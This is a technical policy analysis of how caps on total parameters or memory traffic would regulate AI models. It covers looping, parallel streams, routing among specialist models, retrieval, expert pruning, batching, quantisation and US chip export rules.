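Many researchers leave embeddings out of the parameter count. Liew and colleagues count only the attention and expert weights, which lowers the total for DeepSeek-V3 by less than 0.3%. In a legal cap, the same convention could exempt lookup memories such as Engram, whose tables work much like embeddings and can be as large as the developer likes. A cap on total parameters closes the loophole that lookup memories create in a FLOP cap only if it includes these tables.

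Some models use one matrix for two jobs. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 3.5 billion parameters in which the same table of 0.5 billion weights turns tokens into vectors at the start and scores the vocabulary at the end. Total parameters measure how many weights exist, so it makes sense to count these tied weights once. A developer can therefore use weights a second time without adding to the count.

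Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust a trained model for some purpose. The usual kind adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For one of DeepSeek-V3's 7,168 by 2,048 expert matrices, an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 73,728 weights, or 0.5% of the number in the matrix. One adapter is negligible, but a thousand of them, one for each of a company's customers, have five times as many weights as the matrix, although each answer may use only one. A rule could count the base model plus the largest combination of adapters that one answer can use.

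### The case for counting every weight

The total parameter count is easy to check. A weight file lists the dimensions of every matrix, so an inspector can calculate the total without running the model or knowing its top-k. Some files pack several low-precision weights into one byte, so the inspector has to count weights, not bytes. For a closed model, a regulator would first need access to the file or a trustworthy statement about it.

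The total parameter count also doesn't depend on what users type or which requests share a batch. LongCat-Flash activates a different number of parameters for different tokens, but it always stores 560 billion, so a cap on total parameters doesn't need to specify an average or a maximum.

Another argument for using total parameters is that the total limits the active count. In a model with 671 billion parameters, no router setting or hostile prompt can make a token use more than that. If each weight is used at most once per token, the total also limits the arithmetic done with the weights to two FLOPs per parameter, or 1.34 trillion FLOPs per token for this model. That limit is loose, at 18 times what DeepSeek-V3 does, and it no longer holds if a developer runs the weights more than once per token.

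Only the last premise concerns capability. In the experiments described earlier, stored knowledge tended to follow total parameters more closely than reasoning did. If that holds for large models, total parameters are a better unit for risks that come from a model's knowledge than for risks that come from its reasoning.

*When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out that an operator has to keep all the experts in memory even though each token uses only a few, so the total parameter count determines how much hardware the model needs. A cap on total parameters would also push developers towards models that fit on fewer machines. A regulator may not want this, because these models are easier for a thief or an anonymous downloader to run.

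### The number of parameters in EU law

Two parts of the EU AI Act already use parameter counts to classify models. Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission can use to decide that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk even if it falls below the training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of parameters is the first criterion listed, but the annex gives no figure for it. Recital 98, in the explanatory part of the Act, treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, as displaying significant generality.

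Neither provision limits what a model may use at inference, and neither specifies whether idle experts count. Ling-mini-beta, the small MoE model that Tian's group trained, has 17.5 billion parameters but uses 0.85 billion per token, so it exceeds the recital's one billion only if idle experts count. In practice, the Commission avoids the question because its guidelines use training compute, with an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models.

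### A cap of 671 billion

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a dense model. It stores 40% fewer weights than DeepSeek-V3 and uses all of them on every token, so it does about 11 times as much arithmetic. A cap set at DeepSeek-V3's total would allow it:

| Model | Total parameters | FLOPs per token in the weights | Cap of 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 810 billion | complies |
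| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 110 billion | complies |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 73 billion | complies |
| Dense model at the cap (hypothetical) | 671B | 1,342 billion | complies |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 64 billion | does not comply |

The only model in the table that breaks the cap is the one that computes least per token.

How much the extra arithmetic improves capability is less clear. In DeepSeek's own tests at the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same as Llama 3.1 405B on the knowledge test MMLU and higher on harder science questions, but the two models differ in data and training methods as well as design. The scaling laws predict that using ten times as many active parameters, with the total fixed at DeepSeek-V3's, would hardly change the loss. However, those laws are least reliable in this range, and the experiments on reasoning favoured denser models.

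For dense models, the compute needed for training restrains developers more than a cap on total parameters does. Meta reports using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. A developer who trains a dense model under a parameter cap is therefore likely to cross the AI Act's training compute threshold.

### Running the same weights more than once

A dense model at the cap already uses every weight on every token, but its developer can still add arithmetic by sending the token through the same layers again. *Loop-μP* (2026) traces this technique, called looping, to Universal Transformers and ALBERT, two designs from the late 2010s.

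In the model that Geiping's group built, two layers convert the text into vectors, a block of four layers with 1.5 billion parameters runs repeatedly, and two more layers turn the result into scores for the next token. On each loop, the block receives its own last output and the original vectors. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so an operator can choose the number when running the model. At 32 loops, the model has only 3.5 billion parameters but uses about 100 billion FLOPs per token, which matches a dense model with 50 billion parameters and exceeds DeepSeek-V3.

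On GSM8K word problems, the model scored 0% with one loop and 35% with 32 loops, or 42% with more lenient marking. That comparison overstates the benefit of looping, because the model had little practice at answering after a single loop. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same design to make only one pass. After 180 billion training tokens, the single-pass model scored 1.8% and the looped model 9.0%. The gap was much smaller on most other tests. The final looped model was roughly comparable to an early 7-billion-parameter model from the OLMo series, and well behind a later one trained on five times as much text. It therefore performed like a larger model than its parameter count would suggest, but not like a good dense model of 50 billion parameters.

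Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this gain with 116 training runs. They split a model's weights into those that work once, N₁, and those in the looped block, N₂, and fitted the number of ordinary parameters that would give the same loss on the same training data:

N_eff = N₁ + r^0.46 × N₂

Here r is the number of loops. An exponent of 0 would mean that looping adds nothing, and an exponent of 1 would mean that a repeated layer is as good as a new one. With an exponent of 0.46, looped weights are equivalent to 1.9 times as many unlooped weights at four loops and 2.6 times as many at eight. In one of the paper's examples, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops matches an unlooped model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped model with a billion.

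The researchers present this as a drawback, because at equal training compute the looped models had a higher loss than ordinary ones. A cap on total parameters would rule out the ordinary alternative, so the useful comparison is with a model that uses the same number of weights once. If the formula held at a much larger scale, a dense model with 671 billion parameters and four loops through all its layers would match an unlooped one with about 1.3 trillion. The looped model would need 5.4 trillion FLOPs per token, 73 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Schwethelm's largest models had only about a billion parameters, so this is a rough indication at best. A richer connection between loops also raised the exponent to 0.65, while a common training shortcut lowered it to 0.38.

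Schwethelm and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons at equal training compute, which found that looped models do worse than ordinary models on factual knowledge but match or outperform them on reasoning. This fits the split between recall and reasoning in some of the earlier experiments. If the split is real, looping would let developers recover reasoning, the ability that a cap on total parameters restricts least.

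The gains from looping eventually run out. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained dense models of up to a billion parameters at Meta, with up to 32 loops. Looping the whole stack of layers generally worked best for a fixed number of parameters, but each further doubling of the loops helped less, and in the smallest models performance eventually got worse. Giving each loop its own small adapters improved models with four or eight loops. In models of 300 million parameters, the adapters added 1.1 to 4.3% to the parameter count, while doubling the number of layers added 51%. The deeper model was still better for about the same training compute, so the adapters are mainly useful to a developer who is short of parameters, such as one at the cap.

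Looping also slows a model down, because each loop has to wait for the one before. It takes extra memory too, because standard software stores intermediate results for every loop separately, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes. Neither problem looks permanent. Geiping's group let loops overwrite one another's stored results without lowering performance on a conversation test. Ekbote and colleagues improved a design that runs all of a token's loops at the same time by having each loop take its input from the previous token.

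*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) describes models in which a router decides how many times each token loops through the shared layers. In one set of small experiments, assigning the number of loops at random gave a loss of 3.03, while the better-performing learned routers gave 2.91.

A developer can also run the computation several times in parallel. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of the same text through one model, each with a different learned prefix, and combined the predictions with learned weights. Each additional copy, or stream, adds about 0.2% to the parameter count. In their fitted law, using P streams is equivalent to multiplying the parameters by 1 + k ln P, where k is 0.39 for a model trained on code and 0.33 for one trained on general text. Eight streams are therefore equivalent to 1.8 times the parameters on code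 and 1.7 times on general text. In coding tests, a model with 1.6 billion parameters and eight streams scored 39.1, about the same as a single-stream model with 4.4 billion (39.2). On general tests, eight streams raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score from 53.1 to 55.7, just above that of a single-stream model with 2.8 billion.

Chen and colleagues found that the method also works when the main weights stay frozen, so an operator could change the number of streams after an inspection. The operator could change the number of loops just as easily in a model trained for it. Extra loops add neither parameters nor output tokens, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out about its own looped design. A cap on total parameters combined with a quota on tokens would therefore miss the extra loops, but a count of operations would include them.

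### Several models behind one name

A rule that limits the total parameters in each weight file still lets a developer offer several files as one product. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends queries to one or the other. A developer barred from releasing a model with two trillion parameters could train four specialist models with 500 billion each and put a similar router in front of them.

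An experiment on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, suggests how well this could work. For *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the routed experts in every layer and kept those that mattered most for one subject. That leaves about 344 billion of the 671 billion parameters. The scores below are for the full model and three such specialists:

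| Experts kept for | Maths | Coding | Science | Medicine | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| Maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 4.2 |

A cap of 350 billion parameters would forbid DeepSeek-R1 but allow all three specialists. With a router that recognised the subject, they would nearly match the full model in maths, coding and science. Specialists trained for the purpose might do better still. The three are weaker at work that mixes skills, and none can operate a computer nearly as well as the full model. The full model can choose different experts for every token and in every layer, while a router in front chooses one model for a whole request, unless the models pass text to one another.

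The obvious remedy is to add up the parameters of all the models the router could have chosen. This treats the specialists like the experts inside an MoE model, which count towards the total whether or not a token uses them. Adding up only the models that ran, as in Aguirre's compute causal graph, would not be enough, since only one specialist answers each request. But the wider rule needs a boundary, because many systems can call search engines, other companies' models or software that contains small neural networks, and the total across all of these could be almost any size.

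### Knowledge outside the weights

Developers can also move facts out of the model and into a store of documents. Software searches the store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Documents are not parameters, so a cap on total parameters doesn't limit the size of the store.

In 2021, DeepMind researchers connected a language model called RETRO to a database of two trillion tokens and reported that it predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. Geiping's group measured a simpler version of this effect on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that each come with a relevant fact. All ten models they tested scored higher with the facts, by 5 to 13 points. Pythia-2.8b, an old model with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 44.8 with the facts, while the 12-billion-parameter version scored 35.4 without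 them. Real searches help less, because they sometimes return the wrong passage. The group's own model rose from 38.2 to 49.2, which they take as a sign that it reasons well but remembers little. That interpretation is uncertain, because several ordinary models gained as much.

Looping and retrieval therefore complement each other. A developer limited to a small number of weights could use them for reasoning, run them many times, and have the model look up facts. Retrieval helps less with knowledge that nobody has written down in one place, such as the feel for a programming language that comes from reading a lot of code.

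The rule also needs a way to distinguish a document store from a lookup memory. Readable text is clearly data, and a table of trained vectors is clearly part of the model. But a developer could convert documents into vectors in advance, then train those vectors to be more useful. Under the starting rule above, the vectors would become parameters once training changed them, but an inspector who found a large file of vectors could not easily tell how the developer had produced it.

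### Weights that a task does not need

These methods make a model more capable than expected from its total parameter count. The count can also overstate capability, because many weights contribute little to a given task.

The evidence comes from expert pruning, in which researchers delete experts from a trained model to save memory. They run sample text through the model and score every expert. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the expert's mixing weight times the size of its output, averaged over the tokens that use it. Researchers then delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router chooses among the rest. The number of active parameters stays the same because the top-k does not change.

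The company Cerebras and the University of Calgary tested this on two large models, without any further training. The results after removing half the experts were:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Coding | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Coding | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K2 | Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 64.3 |
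| Kimi K2 | Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 16.4 |

The pruned Kimi K2 has about 520 billion parameters, so it would comply with a cap of 671 billion, which the full model exceeds. A user who only wanted code would hardly notice the difference, but one who needed broad knowledge or long sequences of tool calls would.

The sample text used to choose the experts largely determines which abilities survive. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of code, coding ability collapsed, in some cases to zero. Dong's group got the same result for competition maths on DeepSeek-R1. When the samples covered several subjects together, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 61.5 across eight tests with half its experts, compared with 67.2 for the full model. The total therefore overstates what the model needs, even for fairly general use. With a quarter of the experts, chosen separately for each subject,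 the average fell to 45.2, but DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated DeepSeek-V3, kept 91% of its average score with a quarter of its experts.

Removing experts reduces accuracy more in older models with few experts. When Muzio and colleagues removed an average of two of Mixtral's eight experts per layer, its MMLU score fell from 60.6 to 56.7, and when they removed four, it fell to 46.8.

Researchers disagree on whether the spare experts are specialists in other subjects or redundant. Dong's results suggest they are specialists. But *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that about half the experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss models could be removed without lowering scores, and that the pattern was much the same in every subject. That study used deliberately general samples to choose experts, and it acknowledges that this may have hidden the specialists.

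Better pruning methods keep lowering the number of weights that a task appears to need. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) choose a group of experts that together reproduce the layer's output, then adjust the experts that remain. Their method beats the best earlier ones by up to 16 points on maths and coding. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) also take account of experts that work together, and their gains are largest when they remove many experts and test the model on long agentic tasks. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) prunes inside the experts and reports keeping 91 to 98% of performance after removing a quarter of the routed experts' individual units, which also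 lowers the active parameter count.

These results suggest that a cap on total parameters could be much lower for a system meant to do one bounded task than for a general assistant. A company that wanted DeepSeek-R1 only for maths could meet a cap of 350 billion without losing accuracy, and Dong's method needs only 25 sample problems to choose the experts. The smaller model would also be worse at most other tasks (the version pruned for maths scored 3.5 instead of 40.5 at operating a computer), which a regulator of single-purpose systems might welcome.

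However, related abilities survive pruning. The version pruned for science kept most of its ability in maths and medicine. Neither Dong's nor Lasby's group trained its models further after pruning, so their results do not show how quickly further training could restore the lost abilities. An inspector also could not tell from the parameter count alone which task a system was for, because the pruned maths, coding and science versions of DeepSeek-R1 all have 344 billion parameters.

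## Memory traffic as the unit

Memory traffic counts a weight each time the hardware fetches it, whereas total parameters include every weight, whether or not a token uses it. Memory traffic also includes the stored context that the model reads for every new token. This traffic usually limits the speed of text generation, but it depends on the batch, so the same model can have very different figures on two machines.

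### Why generation waits for memory

An AI processor has a small amount of memory on the chip itself and far more in separate chips beside it, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Operators normally keep a large model's weights in HBM. The processor can load the next weights while it computes with the current ones, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs. For a dense model, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes this as:

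time per step = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of weights and b the number of tokens in the batch. B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is the arithmetic speed in FLOP/s.

Nvidia's H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second and do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At one byte per weight, a single DeepSeek-V3 token needs 36.6 GB of weights, which takes 11 milliseconds to read at that speed. The arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds. (The model doesn't fit on one H100, but adding chips divides both times equally.)

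In a dense model, a larger batch adds arithmetic without adding weight reads. The arithmetic takes as long as the weight reads when the batch size in tokens is b = pC/(2B), where p is bytes per parameter, C is arithmetic operations per second and B is memory bandwidth in bytes per second. On an H100, that is about 300 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 5,500 tokens, leaving attention aside, because it reads nearly all its weights for a large batch but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

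The processor must also read the keys and values stored for earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. In DeepSeek-V3's compressed form, each earlier token takes up 576 numbers per layer, or about 70 kilobytes over 61 layers at two bytes per number. For every new token, the processor therefore reads 0.28 GB of cache when there are 4,000 earlier tokens and 9 GB when there are 128,000. Uncompressed keys and values would take 71 times as much. Different users have different contexts, so a larger batch generally does not reduce this part of the traffic per token.

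Erdil expects the extra arithmetic that the compressed form needs to become the bottleneck in long contexts, which is unusual among transformers.

### How many experts a batch reads

In an MoE model, the hardware must read every expert that at least one token in the batch uses. Suppose a layer has n experts and each token uses a fraction 1/s of them. The chance that a token does not use a particular expert is 1 − 1/s. If the tokens choose independently, the chance that none of the b tokens uses it is (1 − 1/s)^b. Adding up over all the experts gives Erdil's formula for the expected number read:

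experts read per layer = n(1 − (1 − 1/s)^b)

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight, so n is 256 and s is 32. The table below also includes the weights that every token uses, such as attention and the shared experts, which the hardware reads once per step for the whole batch. It assumes one byte per weight and leaves out the traffic from reading the context.

| Tokens in the batch | Routed experts read per layer | Experts read per layer, per token | Weight traffic per token | FLOPs per token |
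|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 36.6 GB | 73 billion |
| 8 | 57 | 7.2 | 20.4 GB | 73 billion |
| 32 | 163 | 5.1 | 13.5 GB | 73 billion |
| 128 | 252 | 2.0 | 5.1 GB | 73 billion |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.65 GB | 73 billion |

The weight traffic per token falls by a factor of 56 from the first row to the last, although the model does the same calculation for each token. For a token processed alone, the traffic equals the size of the active parameters in bytes. In a very large batch, it is close to the size of all the parameters divided by the number of tokens. A dense model with 671 billion weights would also read about 0.66 GB per token in a batch of 1,024, despite doing 18 times as much arithmetic.

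A cap on traffic would therefore restrict active parameters on a lightly loaded machine and total parameters on a busy one. The restriction on total parameters is an advantage over a cap on FLOPs. If DeepSeek gave each layer 2,560 routed experts and still used eight per token, FLOPs per token would rise by less than 3%. Weight traffic in a batch of 1,024 would rise from 0.65 GB to 6.1 GB per token, because the tokens would use many more experts between them. For a token processed alone, traffic would hardly change.

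### Uneven routing

The formula assumes that tokens choose experts independently and that all experts are equally popular. Erdil notes that DeepSeek-V3's shared expert breaks the second assumption, which is why the table counts it separately. If some routed experts are more popular than others, or if the tokens in a batch are similar, more tokens choose the same experts and processing the batch requires reading fewer experts. The formula is therefore more likely to overestimate traffic than underestimate it.

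*MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) recorded which experts several models used while solving problems from the MATH benchmark. With a batch of eight, DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, used 18.4% of its parameters. The formula predicts 24%, once it includes the weights that always run. Qwen1.5-MoE, a smaller model with 60 routed experts per layer, used 47%, and the formula predicts about 50%. The gap may be larger for DeepSeek-R1 because mathematics problems are more alike than a typical mix of requests.

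They also propose a bandwidth measure based on the experts actually used:

bandwidth used = (weights read + KV cache read) / time per output token

Dividing this by the hardware's peak bandwidth gives sparse memory bandwidth utilisation (S-MBU). The older measure uses the size of the whole model in the numerator, so it overstates the traffic threefold for a layer that uses one of its three equal experts.

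They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, at 0.1 seconds per token, needs 1,040 GB/s of memory bandwidth for a batch of one and 18,901 GB/s when all its experts are in use. They consider the first figure feasible on a consumer graphics card if the system keeps some experts in ordinary computer memory, but think the second needs a data-centre server. Both figures are about 2.8 times what one byte per weight would give, presumably because they are based on a wider number format and include other traffic. A regulator would have to specify the number format and which traffic counts before setting a limit in gigabytes.

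### Comparing MoE and dense models

Batch size can also reverse the ranking of two models. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026) argue in *The qs Inequality* that inference efficiency depends on how many tokens use each weight once the hardware has read it. In a dense model, every token in the batch uses each weight, whereas an expert in an MoE model serves an average of bk/E tokens, where b is the batch size, k is the number of experts selected per token, and E is the total number of experts.

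The two researchers, from the chip company AMD, compare each MoE model with a dense model of equal quality. They assume that the dense model needs q times as many active parameters, and set q to 5 based on earlier training results. When the batch is large enough to use all the experts, the MoE model's weight traffic per token is 1/(qs) times the dense model's, where s is now the share of experts in use, k/E. For DeepSeek-V3, this ratio is 6.4.

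They then modelled DeepSeek-V3 and the dense model on 64 processors with 180 GB of memory each. At a context of about 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 could serve 244 requests at once and used each expert weight it read for 7.6 tokens. The dense model could serve 267 requests and used every weight for all of them. The dense model produced 2.1 times as many tokens per second at a context of 1,000 tokens, 5.3 times as many at 16,000 and 4.5 times as many at 128,000. At 16 million tokens, where each model could serve only one request, they were equally fast.

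These figures come from a cost model, and two of its assumptions probably exaggerate the gap. First, it treats the share of experts in use, 1/32, as the share of all parameters in use, which makes the dense model only 105 billion parameters. If the dense model were five times DeepSeek-V3's real active count, it would have 183 billion parameters, and the MoE model would move 3.7 times as many weight bytes instead of 6.4.

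Second, it seems to underestimate the memory traffic from reading the context. In its breakdown at 128,000 tokens, memory access takes 433 units of time for the MoE model and 72 for the dense one. Both read the same context, so context can account for at most a sixth of the MoE model's figure. But at the 70 kilobytes per earlier token calculated above, context would be about three quarters of the bytes, and the MoE model would move only about 25% more data than the dense one. The breakdown also shows memory as the main bottleneck at this length, whereas Erdil expects arithmetic to limit models with this kind of attention.

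The comparison depends on batch size even without those assumptions. For a single token, DeepSeek-V3 reads 37 GB of weights and the dense model reads 105 or 183 GB. By the batch formula, DeepSeek-V3 reads more per token than the dense model once a batch reaches somewhere between five and ten tokens. If the two models are equally capable, a cap on traffic would favour DeepSeek-V3 on a private computer and the dense model in a data centre.

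A rule that counted only reads from memory would also miss the bytes sent over the network connecting the chips. In the comparison at 1,000 tokens, the MoE model spent most of its time sending tokens over this network to reach the right experts, which took 17 times as long as its arithmetic.

### Serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a service of realistic size that runs Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active) on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer. At four bits per weight, each decoding step reads 500 GB of weights, plus about 0.28 GB of context for each user.

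Reading the weights for all 1,000 steps takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and reading the context adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. With 100 users, the traffic is about 5.3 GB per output token. With 870 users, it falls to 0.85 GB, a third of which is context. These figures assume that each step reads 500 GB of weights, which is too high for batches of fewer than about 100 users because some experts are not read.

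Prompt tokens cause far less traffic than output tokens, because one read of the weights serves all the prompt tokens together (800,000 of them if there are 100 users). In this idealised calculation, a prompt token causes about 0.7 megabytes of traffic, roughly 1/8,000 as much as an output token, for a similar amount of arithmetic. Any service with long prompts could therefore easily meet a cap on average traffic per token.

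Operators can also process the next users' prompts on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during writing. With this overlap, Epoch AI finds that arithmetic starts to limit the whole service at about 870 users per rack, or at 130 users if prompts are 25,000 tokens long. Memory is therefore not always the bottleneck for a busy service, even though it limits the writing phase on its own.

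When Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, the best fit put the hardware's achieved memory bandwidth at only 30% of its rated value. That figure also reflects the time chips spend communicating with one another. An inspector who multiplied rated bandwidth by running time could therefore overestimate the bytes moved more than threefold.

### The case for counting bytes

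Memory traffic is a physical quantity, and processors have built-in counters for it that engineers use to find bottlenecks. An inspector could in principle use these counters to measure it without the model's configuration file, which is needed to count active parameters.

Memory traffic also counts weights and context in the same unit. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters at any context length, but in a batch of 1,024 its traffic per token rises from 0.9 GB with 4,000 earlier tokens to 9.7 GB with 128,000. Such a batch would need more than nine terabytes of memory just to store the 128,000-token contexts. A regulator worried about systems that work on one task for hours, building up a long context, might want the count to reflect this increase.

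US export controls provide a precedent for regulating memory bandwidth. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 chip or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier rules. By late July, the government was signalling that it might allow the sales, Fortune (2025) reported.

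In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used memory bandwidth as a criterion in its export policy for chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have less than 6,500 GB/s of bandwidth to its DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP measures arithmetic speed as a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips.

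The exporter must have an independent US laboratory confirm the chip's specifications, including its bandwidth, and the laboratory may test a sample from each batch. A laboratory can do this because peak bandwidth is a property of the chip. Memory traffic per token also depends on the model, the number of users and the length of their contexts, so a laboratory could not certify it in the same way.

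The rule also limits each chip's rate of memory traffic, not the total bytes moved for a task. A chip at the limit could read the weights for 178 DeepSeek-V3 tokens a second when processing them one at a time, or about 9,900 a second in batches of 1,024, if it could hold its share of the model and handling the context took no time. An operator who wanted more could add chips. BIS separately limits quantity by requiring that a product's total TPP exported to China and Macau be no more than half the total shipped to US customers.

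In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. The rule's threshold for a whole facility is 12 million in aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The precedent for using bandwidth therefore applies to single chips, while for computing power supplied as a service the government chose a measure of arithmetic performance.

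### Larger batches and drafted tokens

The simplest way around a traffic cap is to process more tokens together. Under a cap of 1 GB of weight traffic per token, DeepSeek-V3 would comply with any batch of at least 670 tokens. A large company could reach that batch size by serving many customers on the same hardware, while someone running the same weights for one conversation would use 37 times the limit.

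A single user can also fill a batch, for example by running 1,000 attempts at the same problem and keeping the best. This reduces weight traffic per token because the attempts can share each read of the weights. They can also share the stored context of the prompt. The cap would therefore be easiest to meet for the kind of use it might be meant to restrain.

Speculative decoding gets a similar effect within one answer. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that pass a statistical test and discarding everything after the first failure. Erdil estimates the expected number of tokens gained per pass as:

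(1 − α^γ)/(1 − α)

Here γ is the number of drafted tokens and α is the chance that the large model accepts each one. If α is 0.8, a typical value in his tests, five drafted tokens yield 3.4 tokens on average. In a large batch that already uses every expert, weight traffic per token therefore falls by a factor of 3.4. The large model's FLOPs per token rise by about half, because it also processes the tokens it rejects.

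Speculative decoding saves little memory traffic when an MoE model serves a single user. If five drafted tokens were routed to experts independently, DeepSeek-V3 would read 112 GB to check them, or 33 GB per token gained, compared with 37 GB per token without drafting.

### Fewer bits per weight

Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A limit of 37 GB for a token processed alone allows about 18 billion active parameters at 16 bits each, 37 billion at eight bits and 74 billion at four. Kimi K2.6 has 50% more weights in total than DeepSeek-V3. But at the four bits that Epoch AI assumes, it moves about 16 GB of weights for a single token, less than half as much as DeepSeek-V3 at eight bits.

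Quantisation usually costs some accuracy, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so developers can't keep reducing precision indefinitely. Going from eight bits to two would cut traffic by a factor of four, far less than the factor of 56 from batching. A regulator could remove the incentive to quantise by counting weights read instead of bytes, much as the European Commission counts operations regardless of their precision. The same rule would have to apply to the stored context, which operators can also compress. But an inspector would then need to know the number format to use a byte counter.

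### Weights in on-chip memory

If a weight stays on the chip between tokens, the hardware doesn't need to fetch it from HBM, but on-chip space is limited. Erdil gives an H100's main on-chip cache as 50 megabytes, so holding all of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight would take more than 13,000 H100s. About 320 could hold the 16 billion weights that every token uses, which would reduce the traffic for a single token from 37 GB to 20 GB.

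Looped models need far less space. The repeated block in the Geiping group's model has 1.5 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it would fit in the caches of 30 H100s. The operator could then run the block 32 or 100 times per token without reading it from HBM again. This would require software that kept other data from displacing the weights, but some companies, such as Groq, also sell chips designed around on-chip memory. A large enough cluster of these chips could generate text while a DRAM counter recorded almost no weight traffic.

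A regulator who borrowed the January export rule's definition would leave the same gap. The definition counts bandwidth between a chip and DRAM, so its wording excludes memory on the chip itself. A rule could also count reads from on-chip memory, but a processor makes such reads for nearly all its arithmetic, so the total would be closer to a count of operations.

The definition would also have to cover slower memory elsewhere in the computer. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, a system that moved experts out of the graphics processor's memory cost nearly 60% less to buy and gave equally accurate answers, but took 2.6 times as long per token. A traffic cap would favor lookup memories wherever the operator stored them, because the model reads only a few rows per token.

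### Grouping similar requests

An operator could reduce traffic without changing the batch size by grouping requests that use the same experts, because tokens that use the same expert share one read of its weights. If all 32 tokens in a batch used the same eight experts in every layer, DeepSeek-V3 would read 1.1 GB per token instead of 13.5 GB.

Real requests would not match so closely, because the router chooses experts separately for every token and layer. A more plausible case is a batch of requests on one subject. Dong's group found that DeepSeek-R1 could do nearly as well in a single subject with half its experts. If a batch of 128 tokens used only half the experts in each layer, its traffic would fall from 5.1 GB to 2.7 GB per token. The full model would still use other experts unless its routing were changed, so this reduction is closer to an upper limit on what sorting requests by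 subject could save.

### Per token, per request or per machine

All of these methods lower the measured traffic, but batching is the hardest to prevent because operators have good commercial reasons for it. How much batching weakens a cap depends on how the regulator divides the traffic.

The table above divides each batch's traffic equally among its tokens, so an operator can comply with a cap by waiting for more requests and running larger batches. Counting only the traffic from the additional experts each token needs would be worse, because the last token to join a batch of 128 would add an average of 0.14 experts per layer, and its count would depend on other users' requests.

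A cap per request would count the memory traffic for a whole answer, so it would also restrict long answers. It would still need a way to divide the reads that requests share. For a 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 with a very short prompt, the total is about 370 terabytes if the request runs alone and 10 terabytes if it shares every step with 1,023 others.

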